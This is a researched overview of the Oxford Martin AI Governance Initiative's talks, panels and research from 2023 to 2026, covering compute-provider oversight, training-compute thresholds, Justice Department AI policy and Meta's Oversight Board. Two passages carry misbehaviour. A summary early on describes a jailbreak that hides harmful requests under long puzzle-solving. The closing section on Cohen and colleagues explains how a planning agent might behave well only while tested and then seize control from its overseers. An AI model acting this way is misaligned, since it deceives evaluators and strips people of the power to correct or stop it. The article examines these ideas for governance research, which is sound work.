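# Talks and panels of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2023 to 2026

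## The initiative and the record of its events

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a research programme at the University of Oxford that studies the risks of artificial intelligence and the laws, standards and international agreements that might reduce them. It is based at the Oxford Martin School, which the school's *Programmes* page describes as a community of more than 200 academics who work across disciplines on global problems. Researchers from across the university compete for a place there, and in 2025 the school chose four new programmes from more than 60 proposals (Oxford Martin School, 2025).

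The initiative launched on 4 September 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, when the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero* (2023) announced it together with programmes on climate policy and critical metals. The School's director, Charles Godfray, said that advances in AI were "challenging our existing governance mechanisms", and the new programme was to anticipate the risks and help decision-makers draft national and international regulation.

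Robert Trager, a political scientist who works on international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning whom older papers and listings call Michael Osborne, lead the initiative together. Much of their programme concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run those models, mostly on specialised chips in data centres. The research ranges from ways of checking whether states keep an AI agreement to attacks on the models themselves. The initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) summarises one such attack, in which researchers buried harmful requests under long stretches of harmless puzzle-solving and got past the safeguards of four reasoning models at least 94% of the time.

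Open Philanthropy, an American funder, provides part of the initiative's money. In March 2025 it recommended a four-year grant of £4,251,555, about $5.4 million, according to *University of Oxford* (2025), an entry in the grants database of its partner foundation Good Ventures. The grant pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty in a new programme on technical AI governance, and it falls under the funder's work on potential risks from advanced AI. Its stated purposes do not include public talks. The initiative planned to take four to eight doctoral students a year, according to its *AIGI Spring Newsletter* (2025), and seven started that autumn.

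### The public events

The records of 2023 events are on other institutions' websites. Trager spoke on the geopolitics of advanced AI at All Souls College on 17 October, according to OxTalks, the university's events listing. On 26 October, Trager joined an online panel hosted by Oxford's school of public policy, the Blavatnik School of Government (2023), and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The panel discussed the prospects for global cooperation on AI, shortly before the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official, moderated. The other panellists were Ciaran Martin, who had founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the internet governance scholar Roxana Radu, and Julie Owono of Meta's Oversight Board, who returned in 2025 as a speaker for the initiative. The announcement gives the panellists' topics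 but not their positions. It defines frontier AI as technology "even more advanced than what exists today", rather than the best models already on sale.

The initiative's own programme of public events began the following February.

| Date | Speakers | Subject | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2024 | Lisa Monaco, US Deputy Attorney General | AI in criminal justice | Video |
| 25 March 2024 | Michael Cohen, University of California, Berkeley | Regulating AI systems that nobody can safely test | Unconfirmed |
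| 26 April 2024 | Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, with Vili Lehdonvirta, Noa Zilberman and Robert Trager | Compute providers in AI regulation | Video |
| 14 October 2024 | Ritwik Gupta, University of California, Berkeley | Governing data as well as models | None listed; online only |
| 16 October 2024 | Robert Trager, Maike Osborne, Yarin Gal, Ben Bucknall and Marta Ziosi | Meeting for AI governance researchers | None listed |
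| 19 November 2024 | Naima Green-Riley, Princeton University | Chinese messaging on Western social media | None listed; in person only |
| 26 November 2024 | Jeffrey Ding, political scientist | Technology and the rise of great powers | Live-streamed |
| 27 November 2024 | Juraj Čorba, OECD | Limits of global AI governance | Unconfirmed |
| 30 April 2025 | Julia Morse, University of California, Santa Barbara | Historical analogies for AI governance | Video |
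| 12 June 2025 | Julie Owono, Meta's Oversight Board | The Board's human rights decisions | Unconfirmed |
| 12 October 2026 | Andrew Sutton, visiting fellow and former banker | Finance as a source of AI risk and a check on it | Announced; unconfirmed that it took place |

Sutton's talk is the initiative's only known public talk from 2026, and the evidence for it is an advance notice, the Oxford Martin School's *The dual role of the financial system in AI risk* (2026). The Technical Safety & Governance Lab, where Trager is a principal investigator, lists four seminars between March and June 2026 on its *Prof Robert Trager* page, including one by Hadas Orgad of Harvard on how language models produce harmful answers, but these belong to the lab rather than the initiative.

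The archives of these events conflict, so reconstructing the programme requires comparing several of them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Past Events* list omits Gupta's seminar and Morse's talk, although the video of Morse is on the Oxford Martin School's *Back to the future?* (2025) page. The list dates the compute panel to 24 April 2024, but the School's *Governing through the cloud* (2024) gives 26 April. The School's date is almost certainly right, because OxTalks also has the 26th and lists a talk that Nikki Sun, who organised the panel, was due to give at Nuffield College on the 24th, starting before the panel would have ended. Green-Riley's talk is dated 19 November in the initiative's list but 17 December on the initiative's own page for the talk, *Chinese global messaging campaigns on Western social media platforms* (2024). The November date is more likely, since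 OxTalks also puts the talk in that month.

A likely cause is that the initiative's website only went live in early 2025, so someone must have added the 2024 events afterwards. Some text also seems to have ended up in the wrong entry. Cohen's entry includes an invitation to "explore these questions" but contains no questions, while the entry for the researchers' meeting opens with several questions about AI agents that plan better than people do, which was Cohen's subject. The School's pages are the safer source for dates and videos.

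The researchers' meeting was mostly social. According to the agenda in OxTalks (2024), Trager's welcome and four talks took twenty minutes, followed by forty minutes of drinks to help computer scientists and social scientists find collaborators. The lectures and panels presented an argument to anyone who attended or tuned in. They also gave the initiative's own people, such as visiting fellows Morse, Green-Riley and Sutton, a chance to speak publicly.

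### Gupta on data and Green-Riley on propaganda

Gupta's seminar challenged the way that most AI rules of the time identified dangerous models. Only the announcement survives (Oxford Martin School, 2024), so this account of the argument relies on the paper Gupta was presenting. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) objects that lawmakers rely on vague labels such as "frontier" and on counts of FLOPs, the arithmetic operations on decimal numbers used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the EU's AI Act set its at 10²⁵. The paper estimates that training took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini 1.5, so both models were above the European threshold but below the American one.

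The paper also argues that size is a poor guide to ability. On a standard test of picking out objects in images, a model called UniLSeg with 170 million parameters (the values a model learns in training) scored 81.7, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. On another image test, researchers raised the best accuracy from 81.8% to 84.4% in under a year and cut the computation by 42%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because UniLSeg is built for that kind of task, while the legal thresholds are aimed at general-purpose models. The 42% saving is also in the computation needed to process a single image, while the thresholds count all the operations used in training. Even without these tests, though, a fixed threshold will miss models it would once have caught if training methods keep improving.

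Gupta and colleagues want regulators to look at data, both what a model learns from and what users give it later. They distinguish two dangers. A model can retrieve something harmful that it has seen, such as a credit card number. Large models tend to memorise unusual items, so a few harmful ones remain a risk even in a huge dataset. A model can also derive something new from harmless parts, as when it combines a physics textbook and a chemistry textbook to work out how to build a toy rocket.

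Their practical remedy for retrieval is to filter the training data, document where it came from, and apply the existing laws on personal information, child abuse material and classified content. A model not trained on a person's social security number is very unlikely to produce it. Derivation is much harder to prevent, because a model could derive content from two ordinary textbooks in which a filter would find nothing to remove. They concede that derived content is difficult to measure and may be the greater concern. In response, they were developing an evaluation method in 2024 that would plot a model's fluency and correctness at a given task, so that developers could decide whether to shrink the model or prune its data. They add that they would need to rethink their case if models learned to generalise from very little data.

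Green-Riley's talk was about misuse by a state. China restricts Twitter, Facebook and Instagram at home, but in the five years before the talk, Chinese officials and journalists had opened a growing number of accounts on these platforms to influence people abroad. According to OxTalks' *Chinese global messaging campaigns on Western social media platforms* (2024), the talk was to cover what these campaigns post, how it spreads, how they use generative AI, and whether they are likely to change minds. The listing does not include Green-Riley's answer to the last question, which only the audience heard.

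### Meetings behind closed doors

The initiative also brings together officials, companies and academics in private, where participants can explore positions they might not take on camera. The amount outsiders learn about these meetings varies widely.

The best documented of these meetings took place in New Delhi in 2025, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit the next year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) organised it with two think tanks, Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, and India's IT ministry made it an official pre-summit event. The initiative published a guest list that included the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. It also published a summary of the three panels, which covered international governance and safety, social inclusion, and the future of work.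 Participants asked for global institutions that reflect the needs of poorer countries and for attention to caste-based bias in AI systems, which they thought others often overlooked. Apart from a keynote by Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, the summary attributes almost nothing to individual speakers, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic and the Indian government agreed on anything.

Less is public about the initiative's Shanghai workshop on emergencies caused by advanced AI. The initiative held it on 25 July 2025, alongside the World AI Conference, with four partners, including Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Experts from Britain, the United States and China discussed how to spot new risks, what might serve as early warning, and how to respond across borders. The autumn newsletter lists these topics but gives no conclusions. It gives even less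 detail about a dialogue in Oxford between Chinese, British, European and American legal scholars, which covered topics from the state of AI law in different countries to the future of copyright and data protection.

Some private meetings lead to public documents. Early in 2025 the initiative gathered experts to work out how developers should sort advanced AI systems into tiers of risk, and it later published a report on the subject. Outsiders can judge the reasoning in such a report, but they cannot tell from it who objected.

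### Claims of influence

The initiative and the Oxford Martin School both claim that this work has had wide influence. In *Governing AI for the public good* (2026), the School credits the initiative with shaping debates on AI governance at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, turning research into regulation through affiliates in senior posts, and helping to set the agenda of the summit in India.

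Outside evidence confirms some of the access behind these claims. The AI Standards Hub lists Marta Ziosi, a researcher at the initiative, as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since signed. The listing does not show which parts of the code came from Oxford. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived page *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks* confirms that Monaco used the Oxford event to announce Justice AI, a series of consultations on AI. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, includes a photograph of Trager on a panel, but this is weaker evidence because the initiative co-produced the report.

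The senior affiliates are ambiguous evidence of the initiative's influence. Henry de Zoete, now an adviser to the initiative, led the British government's approach to AI as the prime minister's adviser until July 2024, and Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Security Institute before becoming a visiting fellow. Both had this influence before they were affiliated with Oxford.

Some evidence from the summits counts against the claim. After the Paris summit of February 2025, the initiative's central recommendation was that the series should keep its focus on governing advanced AI, with a separate track for broader public-interest questions. De Zoete also called for a summit every six months. The next summit was held in India in 2026, and speakers at the initiative's meeting in New Delhi described the summit's theme as the impact of AI on "people, planet and progress".

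## Compute providers as enforcers of AI rules

On 26 April 2024, Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Janet Egan of Harvard's Belfer Center argued at the Oxford Martin School that cloud companies should help police AI developers. They were presenting a paper published the month before. Three Oxford academics then discussed it: the economic sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta, the engineer Noa Zilberman, and Robert Trager. Lehdonvirta was the only panellist who was not one of the paper's eight authors. The Oxford Martin School's *AI Governance Initiative Event* (2024) page has a video but no transcript, so the paper is the best guide to Heim and Egan's argument.

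In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order both set rules for the most powerful models, but that neither had a practical way to check what developers reported about themselves. Compute providers, companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure that rent out large-scale computing power, could do some of that checking.

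Compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because it is physical and few companies supply it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, so outsiders can detect the site, the owner can refuse access, and anyone with the rental records can count the chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, trace the supply chain from the cloud companies back to Nvidia, which leads the market in chip design; TSMC in Taiwan, which dominates manufacturing; and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

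Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. Banks must verify their customers' identities and stop illicit payments, and airlines must keep passenger records and sometimes refuse boarding. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to have similar duties, but only for the few customers who use enough compute to build or run frontier models.

### What a provider could see and do

The paper describes four roles for providers. As a securer, a provider would protect its customers' models from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and keep customers' work separate. The law could set a higher standard for sites that can train frontier models. Heim and colleagues think current defences would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a state. A provider also knows little about how well an AI company trains its staff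 or controls their access, so a thief could still get in through the customer.

Record keeping would change least, because providers already hold names, payment details, internet addresses, the number and type of chips each customer rents, and the hours of use. They would keep this information and release it when the law required, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. Customers can fake many of the identity details but can hardly fake the number of chips on their bill, although the bill does not show what the chips were computing.

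Power use, network traffic and chip activity all give a verifier clues about what computation is running. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the outside internet. Six compute providers told researchers that they often collect such data already, to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. In one test it distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a commercial data centre, because researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm brought in a regulator.

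The provider also would not normally see the customer's code or data. It could tell that someone was training a large model, but not whether the training data included, say, genetic sequences, or whether the developer had run a required safety test. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the chip proves a fact about a job without revealing the rest. In 2024 this was largely untested for training runs.

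Enforcement is technically the simplest role, since providers can already suspend an account. They could also slow a customer's access, or refuse to start a large run until the developer proved it had notified the government. They could not reliably switch off one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because they cannot tell which model is which. The bigger obstacle was legal, because existing American powers let the government order a cut-off only for foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues therefore called for new legislation with a right of appeal.

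### A training run on ten thousand chips

Suppose that a company rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and on average the company gets 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a third of the 10²⁶ in Biden's order.

Before training began, the provider would know from the rental contract that the chips could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, even if they ran at full speed throughout. The customer could therefore pass the European threshold but not the American one. Once training started, readings from the chips would give a closer estimate, and the total would pass 10²⁵ on day 29.

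The customer might reply that it was training four smaller models, each with about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The provider could check this claim against the network traffic. If all 10,000 chips were constantly exchanging data, they were probably working on one model. Under the scheme in the paper, the provider would compare these readings with the customer's declaration and tell the regulator if they did not match. It would also ask for proof that the developer had notified the authorities.

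Under the American order, the provider would have had nothing to report, because the run was too small and the cluster's top speed of 10¹⁹ operations a second was a tenth of the level at which owners had to declare a cluster. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,000 of these chips. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 34% of their top speed, which implies a lower top speed per chip, about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

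### Ways around the checks

Customers may not want a cloud company to watch their work for the government. Heim and colleagues answer that the scheme mostly uses information providers already collect. They add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals rather than companies, which is what frontier developers are. Providers could also keep the data themselves and report only when they had reason to suspect a violation.

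This addresses concerns about personal privacy better than concerns about state power. The paper cites a 2022 case in which the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and notes that Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence services. A foreign developer with valuable trade secrets would have reason to worry about both.

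Developers could also split a training run between providers to stay below the threshold at each one, much as money launderers break up a large payment. Heim and colleagues expect this to be hard for the next generation of models, because each generation usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used to train today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers.

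That reply depends on a high threshold. In the example, four providers would be enough to bring each share below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer used them one after another, each provider could notice that 10,000 chips were running fast enough to pass the threshold within a month, which is why the paper recommends recording speed as well as totals. If the developer used 2,500 chips at each of the four at the same time, the speed would look less suspicious. This would slow communication between sites, but the providers would probably have to share customers' data to detect it, which could raise antitrust problems.

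When a developer owns its data centres, no independent provider oversees it. Google trains models on its own machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon respectively. The paper proposes applying the same duties to internal use and adding inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly a register of advanced chips. These measures might work, but they amount to regulating developers directly, which providers were supposed to make easier.

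Nobody had tried the whole scheme. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends pilot studies and compares them to the joint experiment that showed seismographs could detect nuclear tests.

### The location of the chips

A developer could avoid these rules by training in a country without them. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could also sell advanced chips only to countries that join. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the allies kept their lead in making chips.

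Lehdonvirta's research shows how few governments have data centres at home through which they could enforce AI rules. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres near a city. The chips included the A100, which dates from 2020, and the H100, then the best on the market.

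| Location | Cloud regions | With AI chips | With A100 | With H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| All other countries | 124 | 52 | 21 | 1 |

Only 30 countries had cloud regions with AI chips, and the only one of those regions outside the United States with H100 chips was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips good enough for training the "Compute North". The "Compute South" has older chips, better suited to running finished models, and most countries are in a "Compute Desert" with no public cloud regions.

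The count gives a region with a few chips the same weight as one with thousands, and it leaves out Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. Experts the researchers interviewed thought that American regions probably had more chips of each type. If so, the true gap is wider than the table shows.

In a later count covering nine providers, the same team found specialised AI data centres in 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. American companies ran 87 of these sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The OECD, which worked with Oxford on the method, has since automated the collection of such data, according to its *AI compute* page.

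Ownership matters because a government can put pressure on its own companies even when their data centres are abroad. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after struggling to obtain data that American providers stored in other countries. It could similarly try to supervise an American cloud company's customers in Malaysia or Brazil, although the host government might object. Countries with neither chips nor cloud companies would depend on other governments' checks, unless they had a market too valuable for developers to give up, as the EU does.

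### Training compute as a trigger

Fixed thresholds also become less useful as training gets more efficient, a problem similar to the one Gupta raised. Heim and colleagues recommend constantly revising the threshold and adding other signs of risk, such as the type of training data or a system's ability to act with little supervision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that an expert panel could make the revisions, but concedes that the panel would still need a way to choose a new number.

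Experts disagree about whether AI thresholds should use compute at all. In autumn 2024, the initiative and researchers at the OECD and elsewhere surveyed 166 specialists on 98 statements about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement that some thresholds should use training compute averaged only 0.28 and split respondents marginally more than any other.

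Respondents agreed much more that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable, a view that scored 1.20. Using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny, which is roughly the use Heim and colleagues propose, scored 0.68. People from the private sector leaned against this use, at −0.17, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that the companies that would face the checks are less keen on them.

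Of the 45 participants in a parallel public consultation, 25 called training compute an imperfect measure of risk, and 26 wanted other thresholds alongside it. Only three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the initiative, has pointed out that thresholds for training compute do not count the compute used for inference (running a model) after release. Most of these arguments miss this weakness. A developer can improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, for example by having the model reason at length before it replies. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord warned that a shift towards inference compute could "derail" governance through training-compute thresholds. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he wrote more cautiously that it would "complicate" the strategy.

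Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is worth three to ten times more training. If that held over four tenfold increases, the gain would be between 80-fold and 10,000-fold, so the thousandfold gain in the example is possible. But the benefits often level off after a few such increases, and it would be expensive to run a model this way for every user.

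Ord expects the same shift to make identity checks on cloud customers and the monitoring of large sites less effective, because training works best with all the chips in one place, while inference can run in many smaller data centres.

Developers can also use inference during training. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind used this method to train AlphaGo Zero, which after 40 days could play the board game Go at a professional level without looking ahead. Ord was unsure whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, the extra compute would count towards the EU's threshold, but the threshold's duties begin only when a developer puts the model on the EU market. A company could therefore build a much stronger model for its own use without outsiders knowing.

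Ord would still keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models are likely to use the most compute. Regulators could test models with a generous amount of inference compute, or set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Ord also wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do, including unreleased ones.

### The law since the panel

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order had also required the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. The department proposed rules for this in January 2024, along with identity checks on all foreign customers. Critics thought such checks would do little against hackers and would hurt American cloud companies abroad.

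The identity checks also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the repeal left in place. The proposal could therefore have survived in part, but it is unconfirmed whether the department ever finalized it. California has since adopted the 10²⁶ figure in a state law, SB 53, which combines it with a revenue test to determine which companies must meet transparency requirements. The run on 10,000 chips would also fall below that law's compute threshold.

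In Europe, the developer in the example would face penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act places the duties for these models on the developer, so the Commission can use its powers without a cloud company's help. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if the model's abilities justify it, so it has a way to regulate the small models that reason at length in Ord's example.

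## Holding developers and users of AI to account

A government could use compute providers' records to find out who is training a large model. Four other talks were about how to hold developers and users of AI responsible for the harm it causes. The remedies differ most in when they apply. Some apply only after the harm, while the strictest would stop developers from building certain systems at all.

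| Talk | Who faces the restraint | Means | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco, February 2024 | Criminals who use AI, and the US Department of Justice itself | Existing law, longer sentences, and tests of the department's own tools | After a crime, or before the department uses a tool |
| Owono, June 2025 | Meta | Rulings by an outside board | After a company decision |
| Cohen, March 2024 | Developers | A ban on highly capable planning agents | Before anyone builds one |
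| Sutton, announced for October 2026 | Developers and businesses that use AI | The price and conditions of insurance, loans and investment | Before and during use |

### Monaco on crime and existing law

Lisa Monaco was the second most senior official in the U.S. Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes. In the published text of the speech, Monaco argued that existing law already covers much of the harm people do with AI: "Price fixing using AI is still price fixing." The argument came from Frank Easterbrook, a judge and law professor who in 1996 opposed a separate body of law for the internet. Courts had decided plenty of cases about selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but Easterbrook thought it would be a mistake to collect these into a "Law of the Horse".

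The US Department of Justice acted on this in August 2024, when it sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, the department's summary of its own record, cites this kind of price fixing as an example of old law applied to new technology.

Existing law is less useful when nobody has broken it yet, as when a developer is about to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made a related objection to Easterbrook in 1999, arguing that the design of software controls what people can do online, much as law does, so lawmakers have to think about the design too. Monaco's speech was consistent with this view, since it praised President Biden's executive order for making some developers test their systems before sale and share the results with the government.

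Monaco also announced that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous. American courts already punish many crimes more severely if the offender used a gun, and Monaco argued that AI can add to the danger in a similar way. If the existing sentencing rules proved too weak, the department would ask for new ones.

The comparison with guns is imperfect because a gun makes almost any robbery more likely to end in death, while a fraudster might use a chatbot only to correct the spelling in an email. A judge would have to work out how much the AI added to the harm in each case.

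Lawyers who advise companies were unsure what to make of the plan. Stellmach, Jehl and colleagues (2024), in *DOJ Puts AI in the Hot Seat*, could not tell whether it would change how prosecutors charged people, and pointed out that prosecutors often lack the technical resources for such cases. BakerHostetler, in *Federal Prosecutors Will Seek Stiffer Sentences for Misuse of AI* (2024), complained of too little guidance and questioned whether courts would agree. The law firm Wiley took the speech more seriously, warning companies in *DOJ Signals Tough Stance on Crimes Involving Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* that the government might become equally strict in civil cases.

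The US Department of Justice asked for new rules in a letter of 15 July 2024 to the Sentencing Commission, the independent agency that writes the guidelines federal judges consult (US Department of Justice, 2024). According to White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, the department wanted a sentence increase specific to AI in Chapter 3 of the guidelines, which contains adjustments that apply to many kinds of crime. The increase would have covered people who used AI while preparing a crime, as Law360's *DOJ Gets Crash Course In AI As Attys Brace For Crackdown* reported.

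The guidelines give each crime a level. At level 20, a first offender faces a recommended 33 to 41 months in prison. Adding two levels, a common adjustment, would raise that to between 41 and 51 months.

The Commission later considered a narrower change. Its guidelines already allow longer sentences for fraud by "sophisticated means", and it proposed that unusual uses of "advanced or emerging technologies" could count as such means. Commenting on the proposal, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free markets, accepted longer sentences for methods that increase the scale of a crime or make it harder to detect, but wanted the Commission to drop the reference to technology. The Foundation's test seems better, because it would allow a longer sentence for a fraudster who used AI to deceive thousands of people but not for one who used it to fix spelling.

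*U.S. Sentencing Commission* (Resch, 2026) summarises the seven amendments that the Commission adopted in April 2026. They cover subjects such as drug offences, inflation and the treatment of multiple charges, and none is an AI enhancement. The full text might still contain the phrase about emerging technologies. Prosecutors can also ask for a longer sentence without a new guideline, and the department says it told them to, but the department's summary does not give the number of cases.

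### The department's own AI and Justice AI

Monaco set a stricter standard for the department than for other users of AI. Officials would have to test a system's fairness, accuracy and safety before using it to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision. The White House budget office required such checks across the government in March 2024. The Trump administration replaced that policy a year later but kept the requirement to test "high-impact" systems before use.

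The department's 2025 AI inventory had 315 entries, 31% more than the year before, with 188 of them in active use, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI doubled its number of applications. The department withheld some information from the inventory, so outsiders cannot check whether every system met Monaco's standard.

Justice AI, the consultations that Monaco launched in Oxford, consisted of six roundtables with police, companies, academics and civil society groups. Monaco had promised President Biden a report by the end of 2024, and the US Department of Justice finished it on 3 December. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), covers surveillance, forensic analysis, predictive policing and software that estimates the risk a defendant poses. It found that most AI in criminal justice was still conventional statistics, such as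 regression models, although agencies were starting to use generative AI.

Justice AI contributed evidence to this report, but the report was written because Biden's order required it. President Trump revoked the order seven weeks after the report came out. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, still called the report "a valuable resource", because the technical and civil rights problems it describes do not depend on who is president.

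### Owono and Meta's Oversight Board

Companies can also do harm without committing a crime. Meta created its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, to review its decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative announced a talk by Julie Owono, one of the Board's first members, as a critical examination of the Board's decisions and their lessons for AI. No text of the talk is known, so the Board's charter and cases are the best guide to what those lessons might be.

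The Board can order Meta to restore or take down an individual post, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly, but it can reject them.

The Board's advice can matter more than its rulings, as a case from February 2024 shows. Someone had edited a video of President Biden to make innocent behaviour look inappropriate. In a binding ruling, the Board agreed that Meta could leave the video up, because Meta's rule covered only videos that used AI to show people saying things they had not said. But the Board called the rule incoherent and recommended labels for manipulated content. Meta was free to ignore this recommendation, but it helped to change policy for all Meta's users. Two months later, Meta announced that it would label far more AI-generated material.

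The same freedom lets Meta act without the Board. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised Meta for making these changes hastily and for not publishing anything about any earlier review of their effects on human rights.

An AI developer could adopt parts of this model. It could let an outside board overrule its decisions to ban a user or refuse a type of request. The board could judge cases by international human rights standards and publish its reasons. Over time, the published cases would show users and other companies how the developer applied its rules.

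Other parts would work less well for AI. Posts are usually public, so the people they harm can find them and complain, but most conversations with a chatbot are private. If a chatbot helps a stalker find someone, the victim may never learn of the conversation. Taking down a post also undoes some of the harm, but a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the values that determine how it works) after publishing them. The decision to train or release a model is more like a general policy than an individual post, and Meta has the last word on general policy. A board for an AI developer would need binding power over releases, which few companies would give up unless the law made them.

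### Cohen on systems that nobody can safely test

Michael Cohen wanted to restrain developers before they built the most dangerous systems. On 25 March 2024 he presented Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, which was published in *Science* later that spring. The initiative's questions for the event included who should be allowed to build AI that plans better than people do (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Regulating advanced AI systems* (2024)). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists to warn about AI, were among his co-authors.

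The argument concerns long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose their actions to reach goals over a long period. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Suppose such a system becomes very good at planning and aims for as much reward as possible. The people in charge can withhold the reward, for example when they disapprove of something the system has done. A plan that takes away this power would earn more reward than one that leaves them in control. The system therefore has a reason to follow the first plan if it gets the chance, even though nobody gave it a hostile goal.

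Cohen and colleagues extend this to long-term planning agents in general, because people can interfere with almost any goal. An agent trying to finish a project has a reason to avoid anyone who might stop it.

Testing does not solve the problem, because a capable agent could work out that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if it behaved badly in a test. It would then do best by behaving well until the test was over. A safe agent would also behave well, so passing the test does not show that an agent is safe. The developers could make the test more revealing by giving the agent a real opportunity to escape their control, but a dangerous agent could then cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent.

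Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should strictly control the resources needed to make them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that regulators can detect a project before it produces such an agent.

The first step of the argument assumes that training produces systems that seek reward. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal, much as a person can learn from pleasure without making it their main aim. If he is right, this step fails for many systems. A defender of the ban could reply that a long-term planner with some other goal would still have a reason to resist interference, and that nobody can yet check which goals a system has learned.

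Regulators would also have to decide how capable an agent must be for the ban to cover it. If they used training compute, they would face the problems with fixed thresholds that Gupta and Ord describe. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes using the extent to which an agent operates without human involvement instead. This is closer to the danger that worries Cohen and colleagues, and a regulator could observe it once the agent was in use. But the ban is supposed to apply before the agent exists, when there are no actions to observe. A regulator would probably need some measure of resources to find the projects worth investigating, and then information about how the developer meant to train and use the system.

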